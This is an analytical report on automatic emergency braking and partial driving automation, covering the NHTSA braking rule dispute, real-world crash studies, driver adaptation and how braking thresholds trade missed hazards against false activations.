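They also want AEB to do more than slow the car a little. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) explains that a system could qualify under the carmakers' voluntary pledge by taking only 10 mph off the car's speed in a single test at 12 or 25 mph. The NTSB thought this "would have an almost negligible impact on fatalities", because most deadly crashes happen at higher speeds. NHTSA is the most demanding, at least on pedestrians. Toyota and Volkswagen asked it to allow contact at up to 6 mph in its tests, and it refused because it considers hitting a person unacceptable at any speed.

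### The car should help all the time

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) responds once an emergency has begun. Makers of partial automation argue that a car that continuously steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead can prevent many emergencies.

The boldest version appears on Tesla's product page for *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a system that changes lanes, makes turns and steers around other vehicles. Tesla claims that the system "keeps you safer" but warns that it does not "replace you as the driver". Tesla's chief financial officer reportedly went further, describing a car using the system as "10x safer" than a human-driven one, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office that criticizes the company. But a supervised car also has a human driver, so its safety record reflects that driver's corrections of the system's mistakes.

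IIHS gives the clearest account of how continuous assistance might prevent crashes, though it doubts that such assistance does. Adaptive cruise control is associated with longer following distances, less tailgating and fewer lane changes. The longer following distance alone could make a large difference. Suppose two cars are travelling at 62 mph and the one in front brakes hard. If the driver behind responds 1.5 seconds later and brakes equally hard, the gap shrinks by 136 feet. A driver who was two seconds behind, or 182 feet, stops with 46 feet to spare, while one who was only a second behind, or 91 feet, hits the car in front.

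Lane centring could help in a similar way. A car six feet wide in the middle of a 12-foot lane has three feet on either side. If it drifts sideways at one foot per second, lane departure prevention may do nothing for nearly three seconds, until the car reaches the line. Lane centring would start correcting almost at once, and the driver might never notice the drift.

A simpler argument is that these systems reduce fatigue. On a long motorway trip, a driver makes many small corrections to speed and steering. A driver who hands these to the car may arrive less tired and have more attention to spare for what other people on the road are doing. Hands-free systems such as Ford's BlueCruise take this idea furthest. But IIHS warns that the same relief can also cause boredom and a false sense of security. A bored driver may turn that spare attention to a phone.

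Under supervision, the driver and the car are also both supposed to watch for hazards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the driver overlooks 1 hazard in 100 and the car overlooks 1 in 10. Together they should overlook only 1 in 1,000, provided that their errors are unrelated and the driver keeps watching as carefully as before.

### People cannot supervise a system that nearly always works

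Critics of partial automation reject that last condition. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Homendy told the board's 2026 meeting on two crashes of Fords in hands-free mode that "humans are poorly suited for automation monitoring tasks". She cited a 2001 study in which air traffic controllers were worse at spotting conflicts between aircraft when they passively monitored the airspace than when they controlled it. The difference was larger in heavy traffic, when a second observer would be most useful. Ordinary drivers are unlikely to monitor better than controllers, who are trained professionals whose job is to watch.

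In the example of the two watchers, suppose the driver relaxes and overlooks 1 hazard in 5. The driver and the car together then overlook 1 in 50, twice as many as the driver did when watching alone. Each makes the other look like enough protection. This resembles Bainbridge's complaint that automation leaves people the tasks they are worst at.

A better system could still make up for the driver's inattention. If the car missed only 1 hazard in 100, it and the same inattentive driver would together miss 1 in 500, a fifth as many as the driver would miss without the system. So drivers watching less when the car does more makes driving less safe only if their attention falls faster than the car improves, or if they miss the same hazards as the car. Homendy thinks the crash record suggests this is happening, and lists four crashes between 2016 and 2019 in which drivers relied too much on partial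 automation.

If this is right, the driver's inattention is only part of the cause. The manufacturer also relied on the driver to do a job that it should have expected people to do badly. Homendy also blames weak federal oversight, which leaves carmakers to set and test their own standards.

Critics disagree about the remedy. IIHS wants better supervision and considers safeguards essential against drivers who "zone out" or turn to other activities. These include driver monitoring, which uses cameras or steering sensors to check attention and alerts drivers who seem inattentive. But drivers can adapt to the safeguards too. Homendy describes a 2024 study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which drivers learned the sequence of alerts and found the intervals when they could do something else.

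A more radical remedy is to make the car responsible for all of the driving. The driver no longer has to supervise, but also can't catch the car's mistakes, so the car has to be good enough on its own. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, interviewed in *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives* (Boigon, 2024), asks why regulators put so much effort into higher levels of automation before making sure that the simpler features work well. Chase also complains that the US government is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking, while delaying the braking standard for ordinary cars.

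Homendy's own solution is to use only some of the automation in her Subaru. She often uses adaptive cruise control but leaves lane centring off. "I know my own limitations: I will get distracted," she explained. Because she still steers, part of the driving always needs her attention.

### Unexpected braking is a hazard too

The driver of the car behind also needs 1.5 seconds to respond. If AEB brakes a car hard at 62 mph and another car is one second behind, the second car will probably hit the first unless it also has AEB. This is true even when the danger ahead is real, and when there is no danger, the braking causes a crash without preventing one. Slow human reactions are the best reason for automatic braking, but they are therefore also a good reason to be careful with it.

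Carmakers have made this argument most forcefully. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, represents Ford, General Motors, Stellantis, Toyota and nearly every other leading manufacturer, according to Fox Business' *Automakers call for 'practically impossible' automatic emergency braking rule to be reconsidered*. In June 2024 the association petitioned NHTSA to reconsider its braking rule. Boigon quotes the association's prediction of "new incremental rear-end collisions" when following drivers do not expect the car ahead to brake.

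Toyota and Volkswagen explained why a stricter standard might have this effect. At higher speeds AEB has to start braking earlier, when it is less clear what will happen next. Toyota argued that engineers can design a system to allow for bends and parked cars but not to predict what the driver ahead intends. A person who sees a slowing van with its indicator on may correctly expect it to turn off the road, while the car detects a gap closing fast. Volkswagen made the same point about pedestrians, who often stop or change direction on their own.

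NHTSA called these objections "largely speculative" because the carmakers had no data to show that needless braking would become more common. The criticism is fair, since manufacturers are well placed to collect such data from their own cars. But NHTSA had no good data either and assumed that the rate would stay the same. In November 2026, NHTSA asked the public for data on this risk in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Its administrator also conceded that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

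The two sides also disagree about who is at fault when a car brakes when there is no hazard. The association compared false activations to the injuries caused by early, high-powered airbags. The safety standard required airbags that forceful, and changing the standard fixed the problem. NHTSA replied that no rule requires a car to brake without a hazard, so a car that does is defective and its manufacturer must fix it, through a recall if necessary.

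NHTSA is right about what the rule says, but in practice a system with the same sensors and less time to decide will probably make more mistakes. Better sensors would help but would cost more, so the dispute is partly about money. Carmakers are not the only companies with a financial interest. Adasky and Luminar, which both supported the stricter standard, sell sensors.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued to overturn the rule in January 2025, but wrote in *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) that the lawsuit "should not be interpreted as opposition to AEB". It would prefer a standard like Europe's, which allows braking to reduce the severity of some crashes instead of preventing them. It considers the American standard "practically impossible with available technology". NHTSA answers that one car in its 2023 tests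 avoided contact on most runs and cost less than the market average, and that the law allows it to set standards that force manufacturers to improve their technology.

Carmakers also want drivers to be able to switch AEB off. The rule forbids a control whose only purpose is to disable it, with an exception for law enforcement. The association and Volkswagen listed places where automatic braking might be wrong, including racetracks, parades and cycling races with support cars, and the association added that a kayak overhanging the windscreen might trigger the brakes. Volkswagen supplied data on more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where drivers can switch AEB off but did so on fewer than 1 in 20,000 trips. Volkswagen took this to mean that an off switch does little harm, though it also suggests that few drivers want one. NHTSA was unpersuaded because American roads and driving habits differ from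 European ones.

Some drivers object from experience. Ottley (2024), in *Are advanced driver assist safety systems really keeping us safe?*, describes slowing gradually in rush-hour traffic when his car's AEB braked much harder than he wanted. He pressed the accelerator to get away from the car behind, but his car would not accelerate, and the car behind hit him at low speed. He blames AEB, although he cannot know whether his gentler braking would have been enough, and he admits that drivers in such traffic follow too closely. He would still keep these systems, but he wants manufacturers to refine them and drivers to keep control.

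Truck drivers have more to fear from a sudden stop. Land Line's *AEB mandate would ‘jeopardize’ truckers’ safety, OOIDA says* quotes the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association's comments on a separate proposal for heavy vehicles. The association wrote that its members were alarmed that an 80,000-pound truck "could unexpectedly brake to a complete stop for no reason". Overdrive's *Are FMCSA and NHTSA skirting Congressional directive with AEB proposal?* reports that it also objected to making professionals with long accident-free records give up control to equipment that may not recognise a real threat. A low average error rate does little to reassure these drivers if they are better than average themselves.

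### Where the views agree and where they part

A person can consistently support automatic emergency braking (AEB) and oppose hands-free driving, because AEB is useful when the driver has stopped paying attention, while partial automation is safe only if the driver is still paying attention. IIHS holds roughly this view. It praises AEB, but its president, David Harkey, dismisses partial automation as "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The NTSB has campaigned for collision avoidance technology since 1995 and has investigated several deaths in cars with partial automation.

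Some supporters of automatic braking also worry about false activations. The NTSB backed a standard that aims to avoid collisions altogether, but acknowledged the risk of false activations at high speed and asked NHTSA to study it further. Consumer Reports (2023), which tests cars for buyers, called automatic emergency braking lifesaving and asked NHTSA to strengthen both the rule's braking tests and its requirements on false activation.

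Ford combines the views differently. It sells hands-free driving and belongs to the association that sued over the braking rule. This may look inconsistent, since both systems have to recognise a stopped car in time. One possible explanation is that the driver is responsible for what a supervised system misses, whereas a braking standard makes the manufacturer responsible for both misses and false activations.

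The remaining disagreements are mostly about facts. The case for automatic braking depends on whether it reduces crashes on real roads, and whether drivers then offset the gain by taking more risks. Its supporters and the carmakers disagree about how certain a car must be before it brakes, since waiting for more evidence means stopping later. The makers of partial automation and their critics disagree about whether a supervising driver can notice a failure and take over in time. Drivers usually have plenty of time to check a navigation direction before following it, so if they follow bad directions anyway, lack of time cannot fully explain overreliance. Better data would also help settle who should decide when driver and car disagree, and who is responsible for the crash if that decision is wrong, but these are also questions of fairness.

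## Whether the systems prevent crashes and whether drivers offset the gain

The largest study of AEB on real roads comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which has members on both sides of the dispute over the US braking rule. PARTS consists of NHTSA and 11 carmakers, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation analyses the data they share. For *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), nine of the carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million cars and light trucks, which MITRE matched with police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. MITRE estimated that AEB led to 49% fewer crashes in which a car runs into the back of another vehicle.

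The carmakers helped direct the study and had an interest in a good result. But a 2025 presentation from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, puts the reduction at 50%, so the study's figure is not an outlier. It is harder to tell what that figure measures.

### Counting crashes that did not happen

Police reports cover only cars that crashed, so to compare crash rates, MITRE needed another way to measure how much cars with and without AEB were on the road. It used the number of cars in each group that another vehicle hit from behind. That number should rise with the time the cars spend in traffic, but it shouldn't depend much on whether they have AEB, because the vehicle behind does the hitting. Researchers call this method quasi-induced exposure.

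| | Ran into the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind by another vehicle | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.316 |
| Cars without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.756 |

Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the odds ratio:

> odds ratio = 0.316 / 0.756 = 0.42

On these raw counts, AEB reduced the crashes by 58%. But cars with AEB tend to be newer, and newer cars crash less anyway. Drivers of cars with AEB may also differ in age or in where they live. After MITRE used a regression to adjust for these and other differences, such as the weather and the speed limit, the reduction was 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%.

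The interval is narrow because the sample is huge, but it allows only for chance, not for the possibility that careful people are more likely to buy cars with AEB. A driver who leaves a long gap will rarely hit the car in front, but other drivers can still hit that driver from behind, so the method would attribute the effect of the driver's care to AEB. MITRE adjusted for age and gender, which capture only part of how carefully someone drives. From model year 2020 onwards, so few cars lacked AEB that MITRE also had to assume that cars had kept getting safer at the same rate as before.

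AEB might also make it more likely that the car behind hits the one that brakes, as the carmakers fear. This would inflate the number of cars hit from behind and make AEB look better than it is, though probably only modestly. If AEB made a car 10% more likely to be hit from behind, the true reduction in running into others would be 44% instead of 49%. For the true figure to be as low as 25%, cars with AEB would have to be hit from behind 47% more often, which would be hard to overlook. Any such extra crashes would still be a harm caused by AEB, and the 49% does not subtract them.

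Other errors are smaller or bias the result in the opposite direction. MITRE knew whether each car had AEB when it left the factory, but not whether the driver had since switched it off, so the benefit of AEB that is on may be slightly higher than the study's estimate. Police never hear about many minor collisions, so if AEB reduces a crash to a bump that nobody reports, the study counts it as a crash prevented.

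All the cars with AEB also had forward collision warning, so the 49% reduction is the combined effect of the warning and the braking. It also applies only to crashes in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead. Such cars made up only about 8% of the 7.7 million crash-involved vehicles in the data, partly because MITRE counted only crashes between two vehicles. A driver who hears that AEB halves crashes may greatly overestimate the protection it gives.

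Researchers will soon have almost no new cars without AEB to compare against. In the year to August 2026, Stellantis put it on all its pickups and vans between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, which completed the carmakers' voluntary pledge, IIHS reported in December. But older cars will remain on the road for many years. *Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a report by the German insurers' accident research unit (UDV), estimates that at most 28% of cars in Germany had automatic braking in 2023. A driver whose car brakes suddenly therefore can't assume that the car behind will brake automatically too.

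### Where automatic braking helps less

Automatic emergency braking has improved over time. PARTS estimated that it reduced crashes by 46% in model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in model years 2021 to 2023. The reduction was smaller in the dark, in bad weather, on bends and for older drivers. It was also smaller when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a large truck, although there were fewer of these crashes to study.

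The results for darkness and bad weather matter for reliance because people also see badly in those conditions. A driver should expect less help from AEB on a wet night than its average record suggests.

AEB also reduced crashes less in heavy vehicles. Each additional 1,000 pounds was associated with a reduction about 4% smaller, even after MITRE excluded the heaviest pickups, which did much worse. Heavier vehicles may take longer to stop, but pickups also differ from cars in how they are used and who drives them, and the study couldn't separate these explanations. The vehicles that Stellantis and others equipped last may therefore benefit least from AEB.

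### Injuries and pedestrians

For PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025), MITRE reanalyzed the same data, grouping crashes by the worst injury that police recorded. It compared every group with the same set of cars hit from behind, regardless of the injuries in those crashes, so a crash whose worst injury AEB reduced from serious to minor counts as a serious-injury crash avoided.

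| System and type of crash | All crashes | Moderate injury or worse | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB: running into the vehicle ahead | 49% fewer | 55% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Pedestrian AEB: hitting someone on foot, on a bicycle or similar | 9% fewer (injury crashes only) | 8% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Lane departure warning alone: leaving the road | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
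| Warning and lane departure prevention: leaving the road | 5% fewer | 9% fewer | no clear effect |
| Warning, prevention and lane centring: leaving the road | 4% fewer | 11% fewer | 12% fewer |

AEB reduced injury crashes more than it reduced crashes overall, probably because slowing a car can prevent an injury even when it doesn't prevent the crash. The benefit was smaller for serious and fatal injuries. PARTS suggests that many of these crashes involve very high speeds or impaired drivers. This fits the stopping distances, since a system that can stop a car from 62 mph still leaves a violent impact at 90 mph. Police officers at the roadside, not doctors, judged the injury levels, so the figures are rather rough, especially in the middle column.

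The 42% figure does not measure a reduction in deaths. MITRE tried to analyse fatal and serious injuries separately, but there were too few deaths for the model to produce stable results. MITRE plans to use a national database of fatal crashes instead. Until then, the case that AEB saves lives rests mainly on the reduction in serious crashes and the physics of slower impacts.

The evidence for pedestrians and cyclists is weaker than the table suggests. In the January study, MITRE estimated a reduction of 9% (interval 3% to 14%). The raw counts give 26%, so adjusting for differences between the cars and their drivers removed about two-thirds of the apparent benefit. For AEB for vehicles, the adjustment removed only about a sixth. A better adjustment could easily change the pedestrian and cyclist estimate again. NAIC's presentation puts the reduction for AEB with pedestrian detection at 27%,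 well above the January study's interval, but the two estimates probably cover different cars. Both show a benefit, but a buyer would be mistaken to expect pedestrian braking to work as reliably as braking for cars.

### What insurers pay for

Insurers see many collisions that police don't, particularly in car parks. In March 2026 the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which works alongside IIHS, compared insurance claims for 2015 to 2023 model-year Mazdas with different sets of driver assistance features. Mazdas with only AEB and forward collision warning had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 9% fewer for injuries to other people (IIHS, *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features*, 2026).

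These reductions cover every kind of crash for which the driver was to blame, so it makes sense that they are smaller than 49%. According to NAIC, front-to-rear crashes produce about 41% of repair estimates. Halving those crashes would reduce the total by about 20%. The Mazda result is even lower, which isn't surprising for a basic system on the older cars in the sample.

Property claims were 39% lower for cars with the fullest set of features, which included pedestrian detection, adaptive cruise control, lane departure prevention and AEB for reversing. Reversing AEB made an especially large difference because many claims come from low-speed bumps in car parks. But Mazda was also improving its older features as it added new ones, so the increase from 13% to 39% partly reflects better versions of the same forward braking. Injury claims were 21% lower with the full set, but this could be due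 to chance.

Mazda's Driver Attention Alert, which looks for signs of fatigue or distraction, added no measurable benefit. It starts working only after about 20 minutes of driving at 41 to 86 mph. The average cost of a claim rose with most of the features. Sensors are expensive to replace, and automatic emergency braking mostly prevents slower crashes, which cost less, so the remaining claims are more expensive on average. Insurers still paid out less overall for damage to other people's property with every set of features.

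UDV's database contains only crashes that injured someone and cost at least €15,000, so UDV looked for changes in the mix of crashes instead. Among collisions in which one vehicle ran into another, ordinary ones in a line of traffic made up 59% for cars without AEB and 46% for cars with it. Collisions just after another vehicle had cut in made up 9% for cars without AEB and 20% for cars with it.

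AEB could raise the share of crashes with vehicles that cut in without causing any of them, by preventing many of the others. If the number of cut-in crashes stayed the same, a rise from 9% to 20% would mean that the total had fallen by 55%, close to the American estimate. The match may be chance, since only 41 of these crashes involved cars with AEB. UDV found a statistically significant fall only for typical crashes at junctions, not for ordinary rear-end crashes as a whole. Cars with AEB had braked before 68% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 42% for cars without it.

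The German data also show that AEB can easily be credited with the effects of other systems. Head-on crashes that began with a loss of control were less common among cars with AEB, although AEB is not meant to prevent them. Electronic stability control and lane support are much more plausible explanations. UDV found that 93% of cars with AEB also had stability control, compared with 66% of cars without AEB. For lane support, the figures were 66% and 2%.

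### Whether drivers take some of the safety back

A driver who feels safer may drive faster, follow more closely or look away more. Researchers call this behavioural adaptation, and the best-known example involves antilock brakes. In the 1980s Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed a fleet of Munich taxis, some with antilock brakes and some without. Over three years the two groups crashed about equally often, even though antilock brakes let a driver keep steering while braking hard, which should reduce crashes. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a taxi had, reported that drivers with antilock brakes took bends more sharply and kept to their lane less accurately.

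Taxi drivers are an extreme case, since they drive all day and have a reason to hurry. But in 2006 Winston, Maheshri and Mannering found that ordinary drivers' behaviour had also offset some of the benefit of airbags and antilock brakes.

Drivers may adapt more to antilock brakes than to automatic emergency braking (AEB). A driver can feel the difference antilock brakes make in every hard stop and learn to brake later. Most drivers almost never feel AEB work, so they have little to adapt to except knowing that the car has it. If this is right, drivers should adapt most to systems they notice on every trip, such as warnings and lane centring.

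PARTS's estimates already account for some driver adaptation, because they are based on ordinary drivers, who could have become careless with AEB and run into other vehicles more often. The estimates would miss other kinds of crashes caused by carelessness, such as those from turning across oncoming traffic. A better test would count all of a car's crashes.

*AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) compares crash rates between versions of the same car model, using data on every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018, including those that never crashed. The comparison is possible because carmakers often introduced driver assistance on the expensive versions of a model first. The most expensive Acura MDX, for example, got it in model year 2015, a middle version in 2018 and the cheapest not at all during the period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that yearly crashes per 1,000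 cars fell from 50 to 40 in the expensive version when the systems arrived, and from 60 to 56 in the cheap version over the same model years. The expensive version's rate would have fallen to 80% of its earlier level and the cheap version's to 93%. Dividing 80 by 93 gives 0.86, a reduction of 14% beyond the general trend.

In a regression version of this comparison, the systems reduced single-vehicle crashes by 14%, crashes with other vehicles by 11%, and fatal single-vehicle crashes by about a third. The estimated effect on fatal crashes with other vehicles was close to zero, with a range from a 22% reduction to a 28% increase. The systems included AEB, adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning and blind-spot protection, and the study couldn't separate their effects.

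These are net effects. If drivers had responded by texting more, the totals would include any extra crashes, whatever their type. Winston and Maheshri had already found offsetting behaviour with antilock brakes, so they had no obvious reason to dismiss it here. They also checked whether safer drivers were buying the equipped versions. The buyers' age and income hardly changed when the systems arrived, and people who later bought an equipped car had previously crashed at about the same rate as everyone else. Less driving could not explain the result either, because they ruled out a fall in mileage of more than 4%.

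It is easier to believe that the systems help than that they cut fatal single-vehicle crashes by a third. That reduction is far above the 12% that PARTS found for serious and fatal road departures with the fullest lane systems. One possible reason is that carmakers often add several features to an expensive version at once, so the estimate would include the effect of better headlights or extra airbags that arrived in the same year as driver assistance. On the other hand, Maheshri and colleagues counted a version as equipped even where the systems were optional, which would make the estimates too low.

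### Warnings that may make people drive worse

The Texas study shows that drivers didn't cancel the benefit, but it can't show whether their driving changed. Yang, Agarwal and Konana (2025) studied driving directly in *General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings*, using recordings from the cars' sensors. Their data covered 195,743 vehicles that a large carmaker sold in 2018 and 2019, according to Texas McCombs' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire*, a summary from Agarwal's university.

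Cars with forward collision and lane departure warnings had 5.65% more hard braking and 5.34% more speeding each day than cars with none of the warnings. Cars with only blind-spot detection had 6.76% less hard braking and 9.34% less speeding than that same baseline group. Both differences grew with time. For each extra month with the system, drivers with blind-spot detection sped 0.40% less often, while drivers with lane departure warning sped 0.32% more often.

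Hard braking is an awkward measure here because a driver who brakes hard in response to a collision warning may be avoiding a crash, which is the warning's purpose. According to New Atlas' *Your car's 'safety' bleeps may actually degrade safe driving*, hard braking meant slowing by more than 6 mph per second, or about 0.27 g. Speeding is better evidence of a change in habits because a collision warning gives drivers no reason to speed. It meant driving more than one standard deviation above the average speed on the same stretch of road.

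Yang, Agarwal and Konana attribute the difference to the urgency of the warning. A collision alarm calls for an immediate reaction, which leaves no time to learn from it, and drivers who get such alarms may feel protected and take more risks. A light in the mirror gives the driver time to think and form the habit of checking. This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of system also differ in other ways. A blind-spot light comes on many times in an ordinary trip and shows the driver something real each time, whereas a collision warning may be rare or wrong. Carmakers almost always sold the two urgent warnings together, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

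Buyers who chose cars with more equipment may also have been people who already liked to drive fast. The researchers controlled for drivers' characteristics and other features of the cars. The monthly changes are also harder to explain by a taste for speed, which would normally be there from the first day.

Urgent warnings may well make people drive slightly worse, but these changes in driving had only a small effect on collisions. Yang, Agarwal and Konana estimated that the extra hard braking offset 1.71% of the warnings' safety benefit and the extra speeding offset 1.66%. New Atlas reports that urgent warnings were associated with 15% fewer collisions and blind-spot detection with 19% fewer. Even if the two losses didn't overlap and were percentage points of collisions instead of shares of the benefit, they would total about 3.4 points, compared with the 15% reduction.

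### Whether continuous assistance adds anything

Drivers notice adaptive cruise control and lane centring whenever they use them, so these systems give people the most opportunity to adapt. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2019) studied this adaptation using recordings of two groups of drivers on ordinary roads. Owners who were used to their cars' systems were nearly twice as likely to be distracted with the systems on as with them off. People who had borrowed cars with similar systems for a few weeks were less distracted with the systems on.

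The two groups may differ because people start out cautious and relax as nothing goes wrong, which is how Lee and See expect trust to grow. But the groups also differed in whose cars they were driving, and someone in a borrowed car full of cameras may behave well for a few weeks whatever the car does. Following the same drivers from their first day with a system would be a fairer test. Distraction also does not always lead to a crash, and a car that steers itself may prevent some of the harm that a distracted driver would otherwise cause.

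Crash records show little sign that partial automation prevents more harm than simpler systems do. In 2024, Cicchino at IIHS and researchers at HLDI compared Nissans and BMWs that had partial automation with cars from the same makers that had only simpler assistance. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented additional crashes. Later results from PARTS were similar for lane centring. Cars with lane departure warning and prevention had 5% fewer road-departure crashes than cars with neither, and those that also had lane centring had 4% fewer. For moderate or worse injuries, the reductions were 9% and 11%. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so lane centring may add a small benefit or none.

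Supporters of partial automation can reasonably reply that these studies compare cars that have a system with cars that don't, while drivers use lane centring on only some of their trips. If it is on for 10% of a car's miles and halves road departures during those miles, the car's total falls by only 5%, assuming the risk per mile is the same everywhere. A drop that small would be hard to detect. PARTS also notes that drivers switch off lane systems more than other features, and that its measure of exposure, which is based on cars hit from behind, suits road departures less well because cars tend to leave the road in rural areas but get hit from behind in traffic.

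Carmakers try to measure actual use by counting crashes only over the miles driven with their systems on. Tesla has published such figures for years, and they show several times as many miles per crash as the average American car. The claim that a supervised Tesla is ten times safer than a human-driven car rests on the same kind of comparison. That comparison introduces larger errors than the counting method avoids.

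Comparisons of crash rates with and without assistance mislead mostly because drivers use assistance on different kinds of road. Suppose that a car crashes once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every million miles elsewhere, with or without assistance. If 90% of its assisted miles are on motorways, it will crash once every 3.1 million assisted miles. If only 30% of its unassisted miles are on motorways, it will crash once every 1.3 million unassisted miles. Assisted driving then looks 2.4 times as safe as unassisted driving, even though the system prevents no crashes.

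Counting different kinds of crash widens the gap. Tesla's main figure has long covered crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another restraint, while figures for the average car usually come from police reports, which include many minor collisions. In PARTS's data, 68% of vehicles involved in crashes had no reported injury. If a maker's count left out two-thirds of the crashes that police would record, the useless system in the example would look about seven times as safe.

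The drivers and conditions being compared also differ. A maker's cars are newer than average, and their owners may be older or richer. People also tend to use assistance when driving is easy and turn it off in roadworks or heavy rain. A driver may take over just before a crash, so the count depends on how long after a takeover the maker still attributes a crash to the system. When MITRE adjusted for such differences between cars with and without pedestrian AEB, the estimated benefit fell from 26% to 9%. An unadjusted comparison deserves much less confidence.

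A carmaker could use data it already has to compare how often the same kinds of crash happen with the system on and off, in the same model, on the same roads and in the same weather. Some error would remain because drivers choose when to switch the system on, but it would be much smaller than in a comparison that doesn't match these conditions. The strongest test would switch the system on and off at random for drivers who had agreed to take part.

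### The net effect of each system

There is strong evidence that AEB has a net benefit. Even if PARTS's estimate of 49% is several points too high, drivers would have to get into nearly twice as many dangerous situations to cancel the benefit, and research on drivers' behaviour has not found an increase near that size. Pedestrian AEB very probably helps too, but the estimate of its benefit ranges from 9% to 27%, which is too uncertain to rely on.

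There is less evidence on blind-spot detection, but it is unusually consistent. NAIC credits the warning with 14% fewer crashes. In the Mazdas, blind-spot detection combined with a warning of traffic crossing behind the car was associated with nearly 10% fewer claims for damage to others' property. Blind-spot detection is also the only system here that seems to make people drive more carefully.

The evidence for lane systems is less clear. Lane departure warning alone had no clear effect in PARTS's data, though NAIC puts the reduction at 11%. Lane departure prevention probably reduces road departures by about 5%, and injuries by somewhat more. If drivers had 5% more close calls, the 5% benefit would disappear, so even the modest adaptation that Yang, Agarwal and Konana measured could matter. The estimates already include the behaviour of drivers in cars up to model year 2023, but not that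 of people who have since grown more used to such systems.

Partial automation has not shown a net benefit over the simpler systems that come with it. Any benefit may be too small or too diluted to detect. Gains on some trips may also be offset by losses on others, when a driver who has stopped watching the road meets something the car can't handle.

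## How certain a car must be before it brakes

A car's sensors almost never provide certain evidence of a hazard. A radar echo at 150 feet may come from a stopped van or from the sign beside it, but the software must still decide whether to brake. In effect, it compares the estimated likelihood of a collision with a threshold. If the threshold is low, the car brakes for nearly every real hazard, but also for some signs and shadows. With the same sensors and the same amount of time to decide, engineers can reduce this unnecessary braking only by raising the threshold, which makes the car miss more real hazards.

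### Where to set the threshold

Braking makes sense when the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than the harm it is likely to cause:

> chance of a real hazard × harm of a miss > chance of no hazard × harm of a false activation

If missing a real hazard does 99 times as much harm as braking needlessly, the car should brake as soon as the chance of a real hazard passes 1%. Such a low threshold can make sense because most needless stops hurt nobody, while hitting a stopped lorry at motorway speed can kill. The threshold should be higher with a lorry close behind than on an empty road.

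A car with a low threshold for braking can make more false stops than warranted ones, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets one real emergency per 100,000 km, brakes for 99% of them and brakes falsely once per 10,000 km. Over 100,000 km it makes 0.99 warranted hard stops and 10 false ones, so only about 9% of its hard stops are warranted. Yet its individual checks are very accurate. If it checks the road ten times a second at 100 km/h, it makes 3.6 million checks in 10,000 km and brakes falsely after only one of them.

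The next table adds two higher thresholds for the same car, also with invented numbers. Each row covers a million kilometres and ten real emergencies.

| Threshold | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False activations | Share of hard stops warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 9% |
| Middle | 9 | 1 | 10 | 47% |
| High | 7 | 3 | 1 | 88% |

Moving from the low threshold to the middle one avoids 90 false activations but adds 0.9 misses, which is 100 false activations avoided for each extra miss. An engineer who thinks a miss is more than 100 times as bad as a false activation should keep the low threshold, even though nine in ten of its hard stops are needless. Moving from the middle threshold to the high one avoids only 4.5 false activations for each extra miss, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 4.5 times as bad as a false activation.

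On real roads, the share of stops that prevent a crash would be smaller still, because drivers handle most emergencies themselves. NHTSA counted nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019. That is about one crash per 1.4 million miles (2.2 million km), given that Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year. A car with the low threshold would brake falsely about 220 times over that distance.

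Each new measurement strengthens the evidence, but the car gets closer to the obstacle while it waits. A car that needs 146 feet to stop from 62 mph hits a stationary obstacle at about 37 mph if it waits another half second to be sure. A faster car must also recognise the obstacle from farther away, where it covers fewer pixels in the camera image. At 62 mph that distance is almost three times the roughly 51 feet needed to stop from 35 mph.

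### Ford's rule at 65 mph

Ford chose a high threshold for stationary objects at motorway speed. According to the NTSB, above 65 mph Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle, which Ford defines as one that the sensors have never interpreted as moving. The rule therefore applies to a car that had already stopped when the sensors detected it, but not to one they tracked as it braked to a stop.

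The rule exists because a parked car, an overhead sign and a bridge support all approach the Ford at the Ford's own speed, so speed cannot distinguish them. Ford was also concerned about how sudden, needless slowing would affect surrounding traffic. It told the board that choosing the wrong object becomes more likely at long range, and that its software has to "balance the risk of false detections and subsequent unnecessary braking events".

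Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed to ignore a car stopped in the lane. This is reasonable for cruise control with an attentive driver, but harder to defend in hands-free driving, which Ford's BlueCruise allows at up to 80 mph. The owner's manual doesn't mention the 65 mph rule.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has no such speed limit in the Ford, but it brakes only when the radar and camera together give it the highest confidence rating, 5 on a scale of 0 to 5. Forward collision warning doesn't have this threshold and can respond to a moving object on radar evidence alone, presumably because a needless chime does less harm than a needless emergency stop.

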